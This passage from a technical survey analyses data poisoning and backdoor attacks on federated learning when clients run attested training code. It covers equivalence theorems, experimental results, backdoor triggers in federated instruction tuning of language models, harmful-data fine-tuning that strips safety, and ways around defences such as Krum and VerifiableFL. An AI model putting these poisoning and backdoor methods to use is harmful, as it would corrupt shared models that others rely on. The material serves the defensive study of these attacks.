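where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is client $i$'s loss on its own data and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty for being far from the global model, for example $\lambda \lVert \rho - \theta_i \rVert^2$. In each round, client $i$ adjusts $\theta_i$ and sends the gradient of the penalty with respect to $\rho$. For the squared penalty this is $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_i)$, and its effect is to pull the global model towards the client's own. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the system comes to resemble ordinary federated learning with a single model.

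The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every client's loss is convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learning rate is constant, and the penalty is one of three standard functions of the distance between $\rho$ and $\theta_i$.
- The system has a property called local PAC* learning. If a client supplies enough examples labelled according to some model, its own $\theta_i$ ends up as close as desired to that model with high probability, whatever the other clients supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression.
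- The attack on the gradients converges, so the vectors that the attacker sends settle down to a fixed limit.

Now take any target model $\theta^\dagger$ and any data held by the other clients. The theorem states that an attacker $s$ can drive the global model to $\theta^\dagger$ with a converging gradient attack if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a dataset $D_s$ with

$$\lVert \rho^*(D_s, D_{-s}) - \theta^\dagger \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

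where $D_{-s}$ is the other clients' data and $\rho^*$ is the global model that results when everyone, including the attacker, trains as agreed.

The proof goes through an intermediate attack, in which the client freezes its own model at some crafted value $\tilde\theta$ and otherwise follows the protocol. Suppose that a gradient attack works and that its vectors settle at $g_\infty$. The attacker can find a frozen model that produces the same vector once the global model has reached the target. With the squared penalty it is

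$$\tilde\theta = \theta^\dagger - \frac{g_\infty}{2\lambda}$$

The attacker must then make honest training produce $\tilde\theta$. It draws many inputs and labels them with $\tilde\theta$'s predictions. By local PAC* learning, the unmodified program fits a model very close to $\tilde\theta$, and a continuity argument shows that the global model then ends up very close to the target. The other direction is easier, since a client that can send any gradient can also send the gradients that honest training on $D_s$ would produce.

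Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a model that reads every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on round to 9 as 0, so that its accuracy would be zero. To find a suitable gradient, it used the global model's last change to estimate what the other clients were sending, and cancelled that out. It then turned the gradient into a frozen model and the frozen model into data. Adding 2,000 poisoned examples to the 60,000 honest ones was enough to make the global model adopt the shifted labels.

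The images in that attack were artificial, and many had pixel values outside the normal range. A version with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed far more examples. The linear-regression version has the same trade-off. In theory, one example is always enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a simple outlier check could flag it. The attacker can avoid this by using about $N^2$ examples of ordinary size instead. The gradient attack failed when Farhadkhani and colleagues changed the penalty to one that caps the length of each client's contribution.

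Farhadkhani and colleagues also anticipate the problem with attestation. They point out that a client that poisons its data can disclose the entire dataset and "prove that they rigorously performed the expected computations". In content moderation or language modelling, where people disagree about the right answer, the client can also claim that the data reflect its honest opinion.

Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences against gradient attacks also apply to poisoned data. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two honest clients' preferred models. If $F$ of the $N$ clients are malicious, no defence can guarantee that the global model stays closer than $\frac{F}{N-F}D$ to the average of the honest clients' preferred models. With 10 malicious clients in 100, this limit is $D/9$. An attacker can therefore move the global model further when the honest clients differ more,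 and checking that every client ran the right code does not lower the limit.

The theorem is compatible with the finding that logistic regression cannot produce every gradient, because the client sends something different in each case. In the personalised system, it sends a vector that depends on the final parameters of its own model, and with enough examples it can give those parameters almost any values. In single-step training, it sends the average gradient itself. The set of updates a client can produce can therefore be much larger when the agreed procedure fits a local model thoroughly than when it takes a single step.

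The theorem applies only to the model at the end of training. It does not show that an attested attacker can copy a gradient attack's vectors round by round, and it excludes attacks that never converge. It also puts no limit on how much data the attacker may use.

### Neural networks

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so many parameter settings give the same model and the data do not determine a unique setting. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still applies if clients train only the last layer and keep the rest fixed. The attacker would then need inputs that the fixed layers turn into chosen internal values. Generative models can create such inputs in some applications.

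For networks trained in full, the evidence is experimental. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a network usually has far more parameters, so a single image cannot produce every possible gradient. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, note that it is hard to work out which gradients are reachable, and that an attacker cannot know in advance whether a particular one is. Their attacker starts with the gradient it would like to send and adjusts the pixels of its images step by step until they produce a similar one. The technique comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct training images from the gradients people sent.

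The experiment used a small image network. At every training step, the attacker saw the current parameters and added new poisoned images, which made up between 1% and 48% of the batch. It could not see the honest images, but it had a separate set drawn from the same source. It tried to imitate gradients from three known attacks. One reverses the direction of training, and another turns it at a right angle. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts the average honest gradient by a chosen multiple of the variation among honest gradients, so that the result still looks plausible.

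With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, the Little is Enough attack made training collapse in three runs out of four with 1% poisoned images, even though every poison was a valid image. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning to reduce a neural network to random guessing. The other two attacks at most slowed training slightly at that level. When attackers could send gradients directly, all three attacks cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, with the same 1% share. Restricting attackers to valid images therefore weakened two of the attacks much more than the third.

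The choice of optimiser mattered even more. Adam, which rescales gradients before applying them, prevented the collapse. With 20% of the images poisoned, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, although the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4. With a 1% share, attackers who sent gradients directly still reduced the Adam-trained network to guessing. These results suggest that attestation can remove real attacks when the agreed code includes the right optimiser. A small transformer, also trained with Adam, was vulnerable too, but only to larger shares of poison and with much less damage.

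Bouaziz and colleagues also tested the attack under stricter limits on the poisoned inputs. The attack was strongest when the inputs could contain any numbers, weaker when they had to be valid images, and weakest when each had to stay very close to a real photograph. The regression example follows the same pattern.

An attested attacker's situation differs somewhat from that of the attacker in these experiments. If the agreed program takes one step per round, the client sees each new model before supplying data and can craft new images every time. If the program takes hundreds of steps, the client has to choose a single dataset that will push the model in the intended direction through all of them. Bouaziz and colleagues left attacks with a limited number of recalculations to future work. But a client chooses all of its own data, so no honest examples dilute the poison until the server averages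 the updates.

Lu and colleagues tested the harder case in which the attacker prepares its data once and never sees the training. They first altered a trained network's parameters directly to get a bad target model. They then created poisoned examples whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the target, so that training would tend to settle there. Finally, they retrained the network from scratch on both kinds of data. They did all of this on one machine, with no federated clients. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell. The amount of poison is relative to the clean data, so 100% means one poisoned example for every clean one.

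| Model and images | Clean accuracy (%) | Parameters overwritten | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Poisoned data alone caused most, though never quite all, of the damage caused by overwriting the parameters. Lu and colleagues estimated that reproducing the target logistic-regression parameters exactly would take 1.15 poisoned examples for each clean one, but adding poisoned data equal to 10% of the clean data caused most of the damage. These figures overstate the attack's strength, however, because the poisoned MNIST images could contain values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values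 to the normal range, the 10% attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 26.8 points instead of 63.8, and the convolutional network's by 12.5 instead of 20.1. Clipping input values is simple enough to build into an attested program.

Two later attacks carry the idea into federated learning. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, assume from the start that the attacker cannot change the local training process. The attacker first trains a target model that reads the digit 1 as a 7. It then alters images of 7s until their gradient lines up with the path from the current model to the target. Formally, it minimises

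$$1 - \frac{\langle a, b \rangle}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}, \qquad a = w_t - w^{\text{target}}$$

where $b$ is the total gradient on the altered images. The expression is zero when $a$ and $b$ point in exactly the same direction. Treating the whole path as one long step gets round the problem of planning for every local step separately, at the price of matching only the direction and not the length.

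Zhu and colleagues report that the method beat other attacks in simulation, but the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Twenty of the 50 original clients were malicious, and each created five fake ones, so the 30 honest clients were heavily outnumbered. The attacker could also change pixels by any amount. A server that accepts one client per attested processor would make 100 fake clients expensive, and a range check in the program would limit the pixel values.

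The attack in *PCDM* (2026) needs even less interaction. Each malicious client uses a generative model to make a poisoned dataset before federated training begins, then trains on it normally in every round. Attestation can't detect this because the client doesn't change the agreed code.

### What an attested attacker still controls

First, an attacker controls its client's training data, including the amount, and may not need to falsify any of it. *FedThief* (2025) describes an attack called BadSampler, in which malicious clients train on the correctly labeled examples that the model handles worst. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the attacker can also raise its weight by duplicating examples, and an attested count would still be accurate.

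The attacker can also change the data between rounds, unless something ties the attacker to one dataset. This helps because the poisoned data needed depends on the current model. In the regression example, the label $y = -2.8$ gives the desired gradient only while $w = (1, 2)$.

The attacker can also control the order of the training examples if the program reads files in the order they are stored or takes its random seed from the client. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), one harmful ordering reduced a model's test accuracy by almost 80 percentage points, to 10.7%. An attested program can prevent this by shuffling the data itself, with a seed that the client cannot choose.

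The attacker also decides when to take part, within the server's schedule. In *AnoFel* (2023), a system for anonymous federated learning, clients can join at any time, and a registered client can skip a round by sending nothing. This helps honest clients with unreliable connections, but it also lets an attacker behave well for months and attack near the end, when few rounds remain to remove a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues launched their attacks in the last 50 of 200 or 300 rounds.

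Finally, a client can train as agreed, look at the result and decide not to submit it. The only hospital that treats a rare disease could weaken the model's performance on that disease by withholding its updates in key rounds. The server would receive no malicious update to detect in those rounds.

### Choosing among several genuine runs

A client that can withhold a result has more power if it can also run the program again. An attestation does not normally show that the approved code ran only once. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a system that issues a signed record for each step of the process, linking hashes of the input data, the code and the output. The paper defines this record as proof that "at least one execution" of the code produced that output.

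A client could therefore run the attested program 100 times in one round, with different datasets or random seeds, and submit the update that suits it best, and the attestation would still be genuine. The server's nonce would not prevent this, because every run in a round can use the same nonce.

The attacker gains more when the runs differ more. If only the random seed changes, and the push towards the attacker's goal is normally distributed across runs, the best of 100 runs will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That may be a small gain if shuffling the examples hardly affects the update. Trying different datasets gives the attacker much more to choose from, and a client with no mathematical recipe could use this method to search the reachable set by trial and error.

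Records of the discarded runs would expose the selection, but the client has no reason to hand them over. VerifiableFL joins the records into a graph that traces the final model back to its data, and an auditor checks the graph for gaps. Withholding a record that contributed to the model leaves a gap, but withholding the record of a discarded run does not, because that run contributed nothing to the model.

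The server can make the program deterministic, for example by deriving the random seed from the nonce and the client's identity, so that the client gains nothing by rerunning it on the same data. The client can still try different datasets unless it has registered one in advance. If it has an ordinary copy of the program, it can test datasets outside the TEE, where no hardware counter would count the runs, and run the attested version once on the dataset that worked best.

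## How much damage poisoned data does in experiments

Researchers can simulate an attested attacker without special hardware by having some clients run the ordinary training code on poisoned data. None of the experiments described here used attested clients, but their results estimate the harm that would remain if attestation worked perfectly and every client ran the agreed code.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. In one study, poisoned data lowered an image classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points, and in another it made a language model give unsafe answers to most harmful requests.

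### The case that the threat is small

By 2021, published attacks on federated learning commonly gave the attacker control of 20% to 50% of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that nobody could control so many in practice. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or hack other people's, and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, the paper put the plausible malicious share at up to 0.1% for attackers who only poison data, and up to 0.01% for those who forge updates, because they have to break into the device.

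In the data-poisoning attack, the attacker gives examples wrong labels, either by following a fixed rule or by training its own model and picking the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the shared model's accuracy under plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Data | Clients | Clients per round | No attack (%) | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious (%) | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious (%) |
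|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Forged updates did more harm than poisoned data on all three datasets, with a tenth as many malicious clients. This comparison is shaky because the numbers come from the paper's introduction, while its detailed results for FEMNIST show poisoned data lowering accuracy by about 5 points and forged updates by about 2. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the percentage presumably describes how often a malicious client appeared in the simulation.

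Random client selection explains much of the robustness. When 0.1% of the 34,000 FEMNIST clients were malicious, there were 34 attackers, and the server drew 50 clients per round. About 95% of rounds would have included no attacker, so the honest clients had many rounds to repair any damage.

When the server used norm clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates), neither kind of attack caused a loss of more than one point at these shares. At a malicious share of 1%, the loss was still below one point in most settings. If these results hold for real deployments, attestation adds little protection against untargeted attacks on a large network of phones that already clips updates.

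The attack on plain averaging also needed a lot of data. A malicious CIFAR-10 client trained on 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest one had about 50. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend capping the size of each client's dataset, which they call a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. The server cannot count a client's examples, but an attested training program could enforce the cap.

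Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect on groups of banks or hospitals, even with plain averaging. But the poisoned data in those tests came from a small percentage of the banks' customers or the hospitals' patients. They did not test attacks by the institutions themselves, which they thought unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

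A later paper on spam and malware detection, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), also found small effects, even with larger shares of poisoned data. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points when up to 5% of clients trained entirely on poisoned data. When 40% of clients were malicious and a quarter of each one's examples were poisoned, accuracy fell by 0.81 points for text-message spam and 1.21 points for Android malware.

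### The dispute over malicious shares

Some papers dispute that attackers control so few clients. *MPAF* (2022) points out that an attacker doesn't need to hack any phones, because one computer can emulate many. *Fake or Compromised* (2024) prices a fake client at roughly $1 and a hacked one at roughly $100. In a system with about 3,400 genuine clients, reaching a 5% share cost $179 with fake clients and $17,000 with hacked ones. A 30% share of fake clients cost $1,458 and lowered accuracy by 17 points despite norm clipping. Those clients sent forged updates, so the accuracy figures do not apply to an attested attacker. However, attestation could remove the $1 option if the server admits only one client per genuine device.

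Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator already blocks fake clients. They wrote that an operator that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning. Their low shares of malicious clients therefore depend partly on attestation working.

The cost of controlling a given share of clients also depends on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, 0.1% of a billion clients would cost $25 million. For an app with 100,000 users, the same share would cost $2,500, and 1% would cost $25,000. An attacker with attested phones can type or photograph the poisoned data without breaking into the phones.

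Researchers who agree that most tests are unrealistic still disagree about what share of malicious clients is realistic. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider 1% to 10% practical, which is 10 to 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. They simulated 100 clients, with 10 chosen at random each round, on images, text and tables. In these tests, attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable, and their effects depended heavily on the dataset. The study mixed data poisoning with forged updates, so its results are only indirect evidence about an attacker on attested hardware. Chen and colleagues tested plain averaging because most operators use it. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they reviewed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

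*BadSampler* (2024) presents the attack that uses correctly labelled but difficult examples. It keeps every test parameter within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues had called practical, to show that poisoning can work there too.

Another gap in the threat model is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attackers who prepare their poisoned data once, before training, without seeing the model. They dismissed as unreasonable an attacker who can see the current model and keeps adjusting its poisoned data in response. They argued that anyone with that much access to a device would forge updates instead, because forged updates do more damage. Attestation prevents forged updates, so an attacker with full control of its own device has good reason to poison adaptively.

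### Backdoors from rare inputs

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, and they acknowledged that label flipping can plant a backdoor even when the server uses modern defences. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) had demonstrated this a year earlier. The attacker mislabels inputs that other clients are unlikely to have, so that nobody else's training corrects the error. In separate tasks, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

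They compared three attackers, the first of which is closest to an attested attacker:

- **Data only:** the client trains normally on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled rare examples.
- **Altered training:** the client also keeps its model within a set distance of the global one while it trains, so that its update is short enough to avoid clipping.
- **Altered training and scaling:** the client then enlarges its update, within that distance, to outweigh the honest clients.

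The experiments covered five tasks, with between 200 clients (CIFAR-10 images) and 80,000 (predicting the next word in Reddit posts). In the tests of defences, one malicious client took part in every tenth round. In the CIFAR-10 and tweet tasks, ten clients took part in each round, so the attacker supplied 1% of all updates.

On CIFAR-10, the data-only attack got past norm clipping and RFA, a rule based on a median of whole updates. Krum and Multi-Krum largely stopped it, because training on the mislabelled planes tended to produce long updates. On the tweets, the data-only attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. The attackers who altered training could get past every defence tested if they tuned the length of their updates. Krum sometimes even helped them by discarding the honest updates and keeping the malicious one.

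These results suggest that attestation is more useful alongside Krum than alongside clipping. Attestation limits the attacker to poisoning data, which Krum can stop. If clipping is the only other defense, the attacker can still plant the backdoor this way.

Krum stopped the attack, but it also excluded honest clients with unusual data. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest photographs with the correct label, and Krum never selected any of their updates. Multi-Krum selected them only when several of these clients happened to take part in the same round. Updates from a hospital with unusual patients could be excluded in the same way.

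The backdoor was weaker when honest clients had correctly labelled copies of the rare examples, though it remained fairly strong when they held half of those examples. The attack had little effect when the attacker's dataset contained too few rare examples, and it also worked poorly when the dataset contained only rare examples. In a separate test, attackers made up between 0.5% and 5% of the clients, and the server chose participants at random. A smaller share of attackers slowed the attack but did not prevent it if training went on long enough.

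Wang and colleagues also proved a result about why backdoors are hard to rule out. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ to the rare inputs are enough to make a network misclassify them. Under a technical condition on one of its layers, there is then a backdoored version of the network whose weights $W'$ in that layer satisfy

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

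where $W$ is the layer's original weights, $m$ is the number of rare inputs and $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are. Networks that are easy to fool with tiny changes therefore have backdoored versions close by, and an attacker may not need a long update to reach one. The theorem does not show that the agreed training code would reach $W'$ on any dataset, so it says less about an attested attacker than about one who can forge updates.

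Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by scaling up its update. They used plain averaging with ten clients per round and started the attack after the model had learned its main task. The table shows how often the finished backdoor worked, averaged over eight trigger patterns.

| Images | One round, normal update (%) | One round, update scaled 100 times (%) | Every round, normal update (%) |
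|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 99.8 | 85.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7 | 94.3 |

Attestation and clipping would each stop a client from multiplying its finished update by 100, so the attacker would have to take part in many rounds. In the last column, it took part in all 200, which is realistic for one hospital among ten but not for a phone. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part five times in a row.

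### Harmful data in language models

Many newer experiments involve instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from example requests and answers. In the federated version, each client usually keeps the original model fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested malicious clients that followed the same training procedure as honest ones but trained on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and ten clients, three of them malicious. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds, and each client had 500 examples. The honest clients used real conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The harmful data came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model prompted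 to write it.

Afterwards, they gave the shared model a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that a classifier judged safe.

| Server's method | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Plain averaging | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
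| Median | 23.9 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Averaging, then safety training | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |

The attack hardly affected the model's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness, so an operator who checked only that score would have noticed little. Three other defences did no better than those in the table. Ye and colleagues state that existing defences improved safety by at most 4 points, but some gains in their tables are larger. Krum gained 5.4 points in the second column, and one defence gained 15 on a cruder measure that searches replies for set phrases. Still, no robust rule came close to restoring the original level of safety.

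Ye and colleagues blame the similarity between honest and malicious updates. Both kinds of client teach the model to answer requests fully and directly, but the malicious clients use harmful requests. In a run with six honest and four malicious clients, the updates did not fall into two groups, and Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

The set-up also made things hard for the robust rules. With only three updates per round, a median can tolerate one bad update, but about 18% of rounds would have included two or three malicious clients. Ye and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 and 100 clients, again 30% malicious, and Krum did little better. With 100 clients, 54.6% of replies were safe without an attack. Under attack, 9.4% were safe with plain averaging and 14.0% with Krum.

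The last row of the table shows the paper's own remedy. The server leaves the updates alone and, after the last round, trains the model on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers written by another language model. This repairs the damage without identifying the attacker, but the server's operator has to know what kind of behaviour to repair. Such examples would be much harder to write for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

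Attackers can use safety-style training data as poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes malicious clients that train on polite refusals about one topic, so that the shared model learns to refuse that topic for everyone. Honest clients in the experiments also trained on some refusals, as part of their safety data.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed no malicious clients. Every client followed the protocol, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. All of them would pass attestation. Each poisoned example contained a trigger, either an ordinary word such as "Firstly" or an odd string such as "tq". The experiments used ten clients and two 7-billion-parameter models, trained for 100 rounds on trivia questions.

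When 10% of all the data was poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. When the poison was spread evenly over all the clients, 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%. When a tenth of the examples at each affected client were poisoned, the success rate rose from below 1% with one client in ten affected to above 60% with four in ten.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and FreqFed, which checks updates for unusual frequency patterns, kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed once affected clients were in the majority, which is beyond what such rules are designed to withstand. A third defence, FoundationFL, did not help at any share of affected clients. These results are more favourable than the paper's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

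Other papers from 2026 are divided on whether the server can solve the problem by examining updates. *Safe-FedLLM* proposes a detector that identifies malicious clients from their LoRA updates alone, which Ye and colleagues had considered very difficult. *FedGraph*, which also works on the server, calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored. *ProtegoFed* and *FedDetox* instead look for bad examples on the clients' devices.

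A much larger experiment outside federated learning suggests that a small share of poisoned data may be less safe than it seems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size, even though the larger ones trained on far more clean text. Smaller fine-tuning tests showed the same pattern.

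If this held in federated learning, adding honest clients would weaken a backdoor less than operators might hope. It may not hold, because a federated server averages whole client updates instead of pooling the clients' examples. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues can't show whether it does, since the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together.

### Why the results differ

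Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the share of updates that came from attackers. Attackers supplied about one update in a thousand in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, one in a hundred in Wang and colleagues', and almost one in three in Ye and colleagues'. But *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a small study with ten clients, found that the number of malicious clients can be a poor predictor of the harm.

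In these experiments, ten clients retrained the last layer of an image network to recognise simple sketches, and all ten took part in each of the 50 rounds. In one attack, malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. In the other, they added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as donuts. The table shows how often each attack succeeded under plain averaging, unless stated otherwise.

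| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled (%) | Label-flipping success (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Backdoor success with FLTrust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 97.8 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

Five malicious clients achieved nothing by flipping labels, because the other five had most of the circles. Three malicious clients sometimes succeeded because they happened to hold almost two-thirds of the circles. An uneven split of data among clients can therefore help or hinder an attacker. A hospital that treats most cases of a disease could do a lot of damage by mislabelling them, even if it is only one of 20 hospitals.

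The damage also depends on the attacker's goal. The backdoor needed a much smaller share of the data than label flipping, probably because no honest client had images with the white pattern, so none trained the model to classify them correctly. With three malicious clients, poisoned images made up only 6.8% of the training data. With plain averaging, the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary sketches by at most 0.8 points at the end of training. By contrast, every honest client's training works against an untargeted attack. This difference helps explain why Shejwalkar and colleagues found almost no damage while Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with 1% of the updates.

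FLTrust worked well in this study until every client was malicious. It relied on 1,000 clean sketches that the server had kept from the model's original training. The study is small, with one run per setting, and the backdoor was still growing slowly when training stopped.

The attackers also differed in how carefully they chose their data. Shejwalkar and colleagues adjusted the amount of mislabelled data to suit each defence. For instance, they used small datasets against Multi-Krum because it rejected the long updates that large ones produced. Wang and colleagues tuned the mixture of rare and ordinary examples. In the experiments by Ye, Zhao, Perifanis and their respective colleagues, the attackers did not adapt their data to the server's defence. The robust rules that failed in those tests therefore failed against unsophisticated attacks, and an attacker who chose its data to get past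 Krum or FLTrust might have succeeded even where those rules held up.

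## Checks on the training data

An attested training program normally accepts whatever files its owner supplies, but designers can have it hash the dataset it reads, filter the examples before training, or reject readings that lack a sensor's signature. Each measure limits what an attacker running the attested program can do, but none shows that the data are trustworthy.

### Signed records of each step

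VerifiableFL, which issues a signed record for each step of training, extends attestation to data further than most systems. Rizzini and colleagues surveyed 13 systems and credit only VerifiableFL with full coverage of data, training and aggregation. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *ExclaveFL*. They pointed out that a client can change its dataset between rounds without changing an attestation that covers only code.

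VerifiableFL divides each round into tasks. A client trains on its data and then adds random noise to the update for privacy. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. Each task runs in an exclave, a variant of a TEE that prevents outsiders from changing the computation but does not rely on keeping its contents secret. When a training task finishes, the hardware signs a record such as

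$$r_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(M \,\|\, H(w_t) \,\|\, c_i \,\|\, H(u_i)\big)$$

where $M$ is the measurement of the code, $w_t$ the model the client received, $c_i$ a commitment to its dataset and $u_i$ the update. The records go to a storage service, which nobody has to trust because the signatures expose any alteration.

An auditor then assembles the records into a graph:

1. The auditor checks every signature and discards records that fail.
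2. It links two records when an output hash in one equals an input hash in the other.
3. It compares each code measurement with a list of approved programs.
4. It compares the graph with the one that the agreed procedure should produce, and checks that each client's dataset commitment stays the same from round to round.

Suppose a client trains as agreed, obtains $u$, and sends a different vector $u'$. The next task records $H(u')$ as an input, but no training record has $H(u')$ as an output, so the auditor finds a missing link. If the client skips the noise task, every link may be present, but the graph has the wrong shape.

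If the audit takes place after training, it can detect cheating but not prevent it, because the bad update is already in the model. A server could instead check the records in every round before averaging, which would take little time. In a test with synthetic records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, Guo and colleagues needed 19 seconds to check the signatures and build the graph, or about 19 milliseconds per round.

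### Committing to a dataset

The commitment $c_i$ comes from a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses many hashes into one. The client divides its dataset into blocks, hashes each block, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four blocks,

$$\text{root} = H\Big(H\big(H(B_1)\,\|\,H(B_2)\big)\,\|\,H\big(H(B_3)\,\|\,H(B_4)\big)\Big)$$

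Changing one letter in $B_3$ changes its hash, the hash above it and the root. To check $B_3$, the program needs only the block, $H(B_4)$ and the combined hash of the first two blocks. In a dataset of a million blocks, checking one block takes about 20 hashes, so the program can check each block as it reads it. VerifiableFL combines the root with a random number, called a salt, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about the dataset by hashing their guess.

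If a client changes a file while the program is reading it, the block no longer matches the tree. If the client builds a new tree between rounds, the new root appears in the next record and the auditor sees the change.

Commitments to the training data block attacks that need new data for each new model, as in the regression example. They also stop a client from trying several datasets in a round and submitting the best result. They are much less effective against backdoors, because an attacker can often prepare the data once. For example, a client that marks and relabels some of its images before the first round has no reason to change them later.

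Guo and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect datasets poisoned before training began. *VerifiableFL* instead offers to show that the participants applied whatever defences they had agreed on. The 2024 version had listed poisoning among the attacks that an audit could reveal.

*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related system for clients that hold different information about the same people. A TEE hashes the dataset in advance and compares the hash later. The paper acknowledges the same limit, that tampering before the first hash may corrupt the training data.

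A commitment therefore locks in a bad dataset, such as the hospital's relabelled tumour scans, as firmly as a good one. It could still help a later investigation. If doctors notice that the shared model misses tumours, an investigator can ask the hospital to open some of the blocks it committed to, and the hospital cannot substitute clean copies.

A fixed dataset is also inconvenient for honest clients. People type new text every day, and a keyboard model that is never trained on it will become outdated. The operator could let clients add new blocks while keeping the old ones, but an attacker could then add poisoned ones designed for the current model.

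### Overhead and hardware

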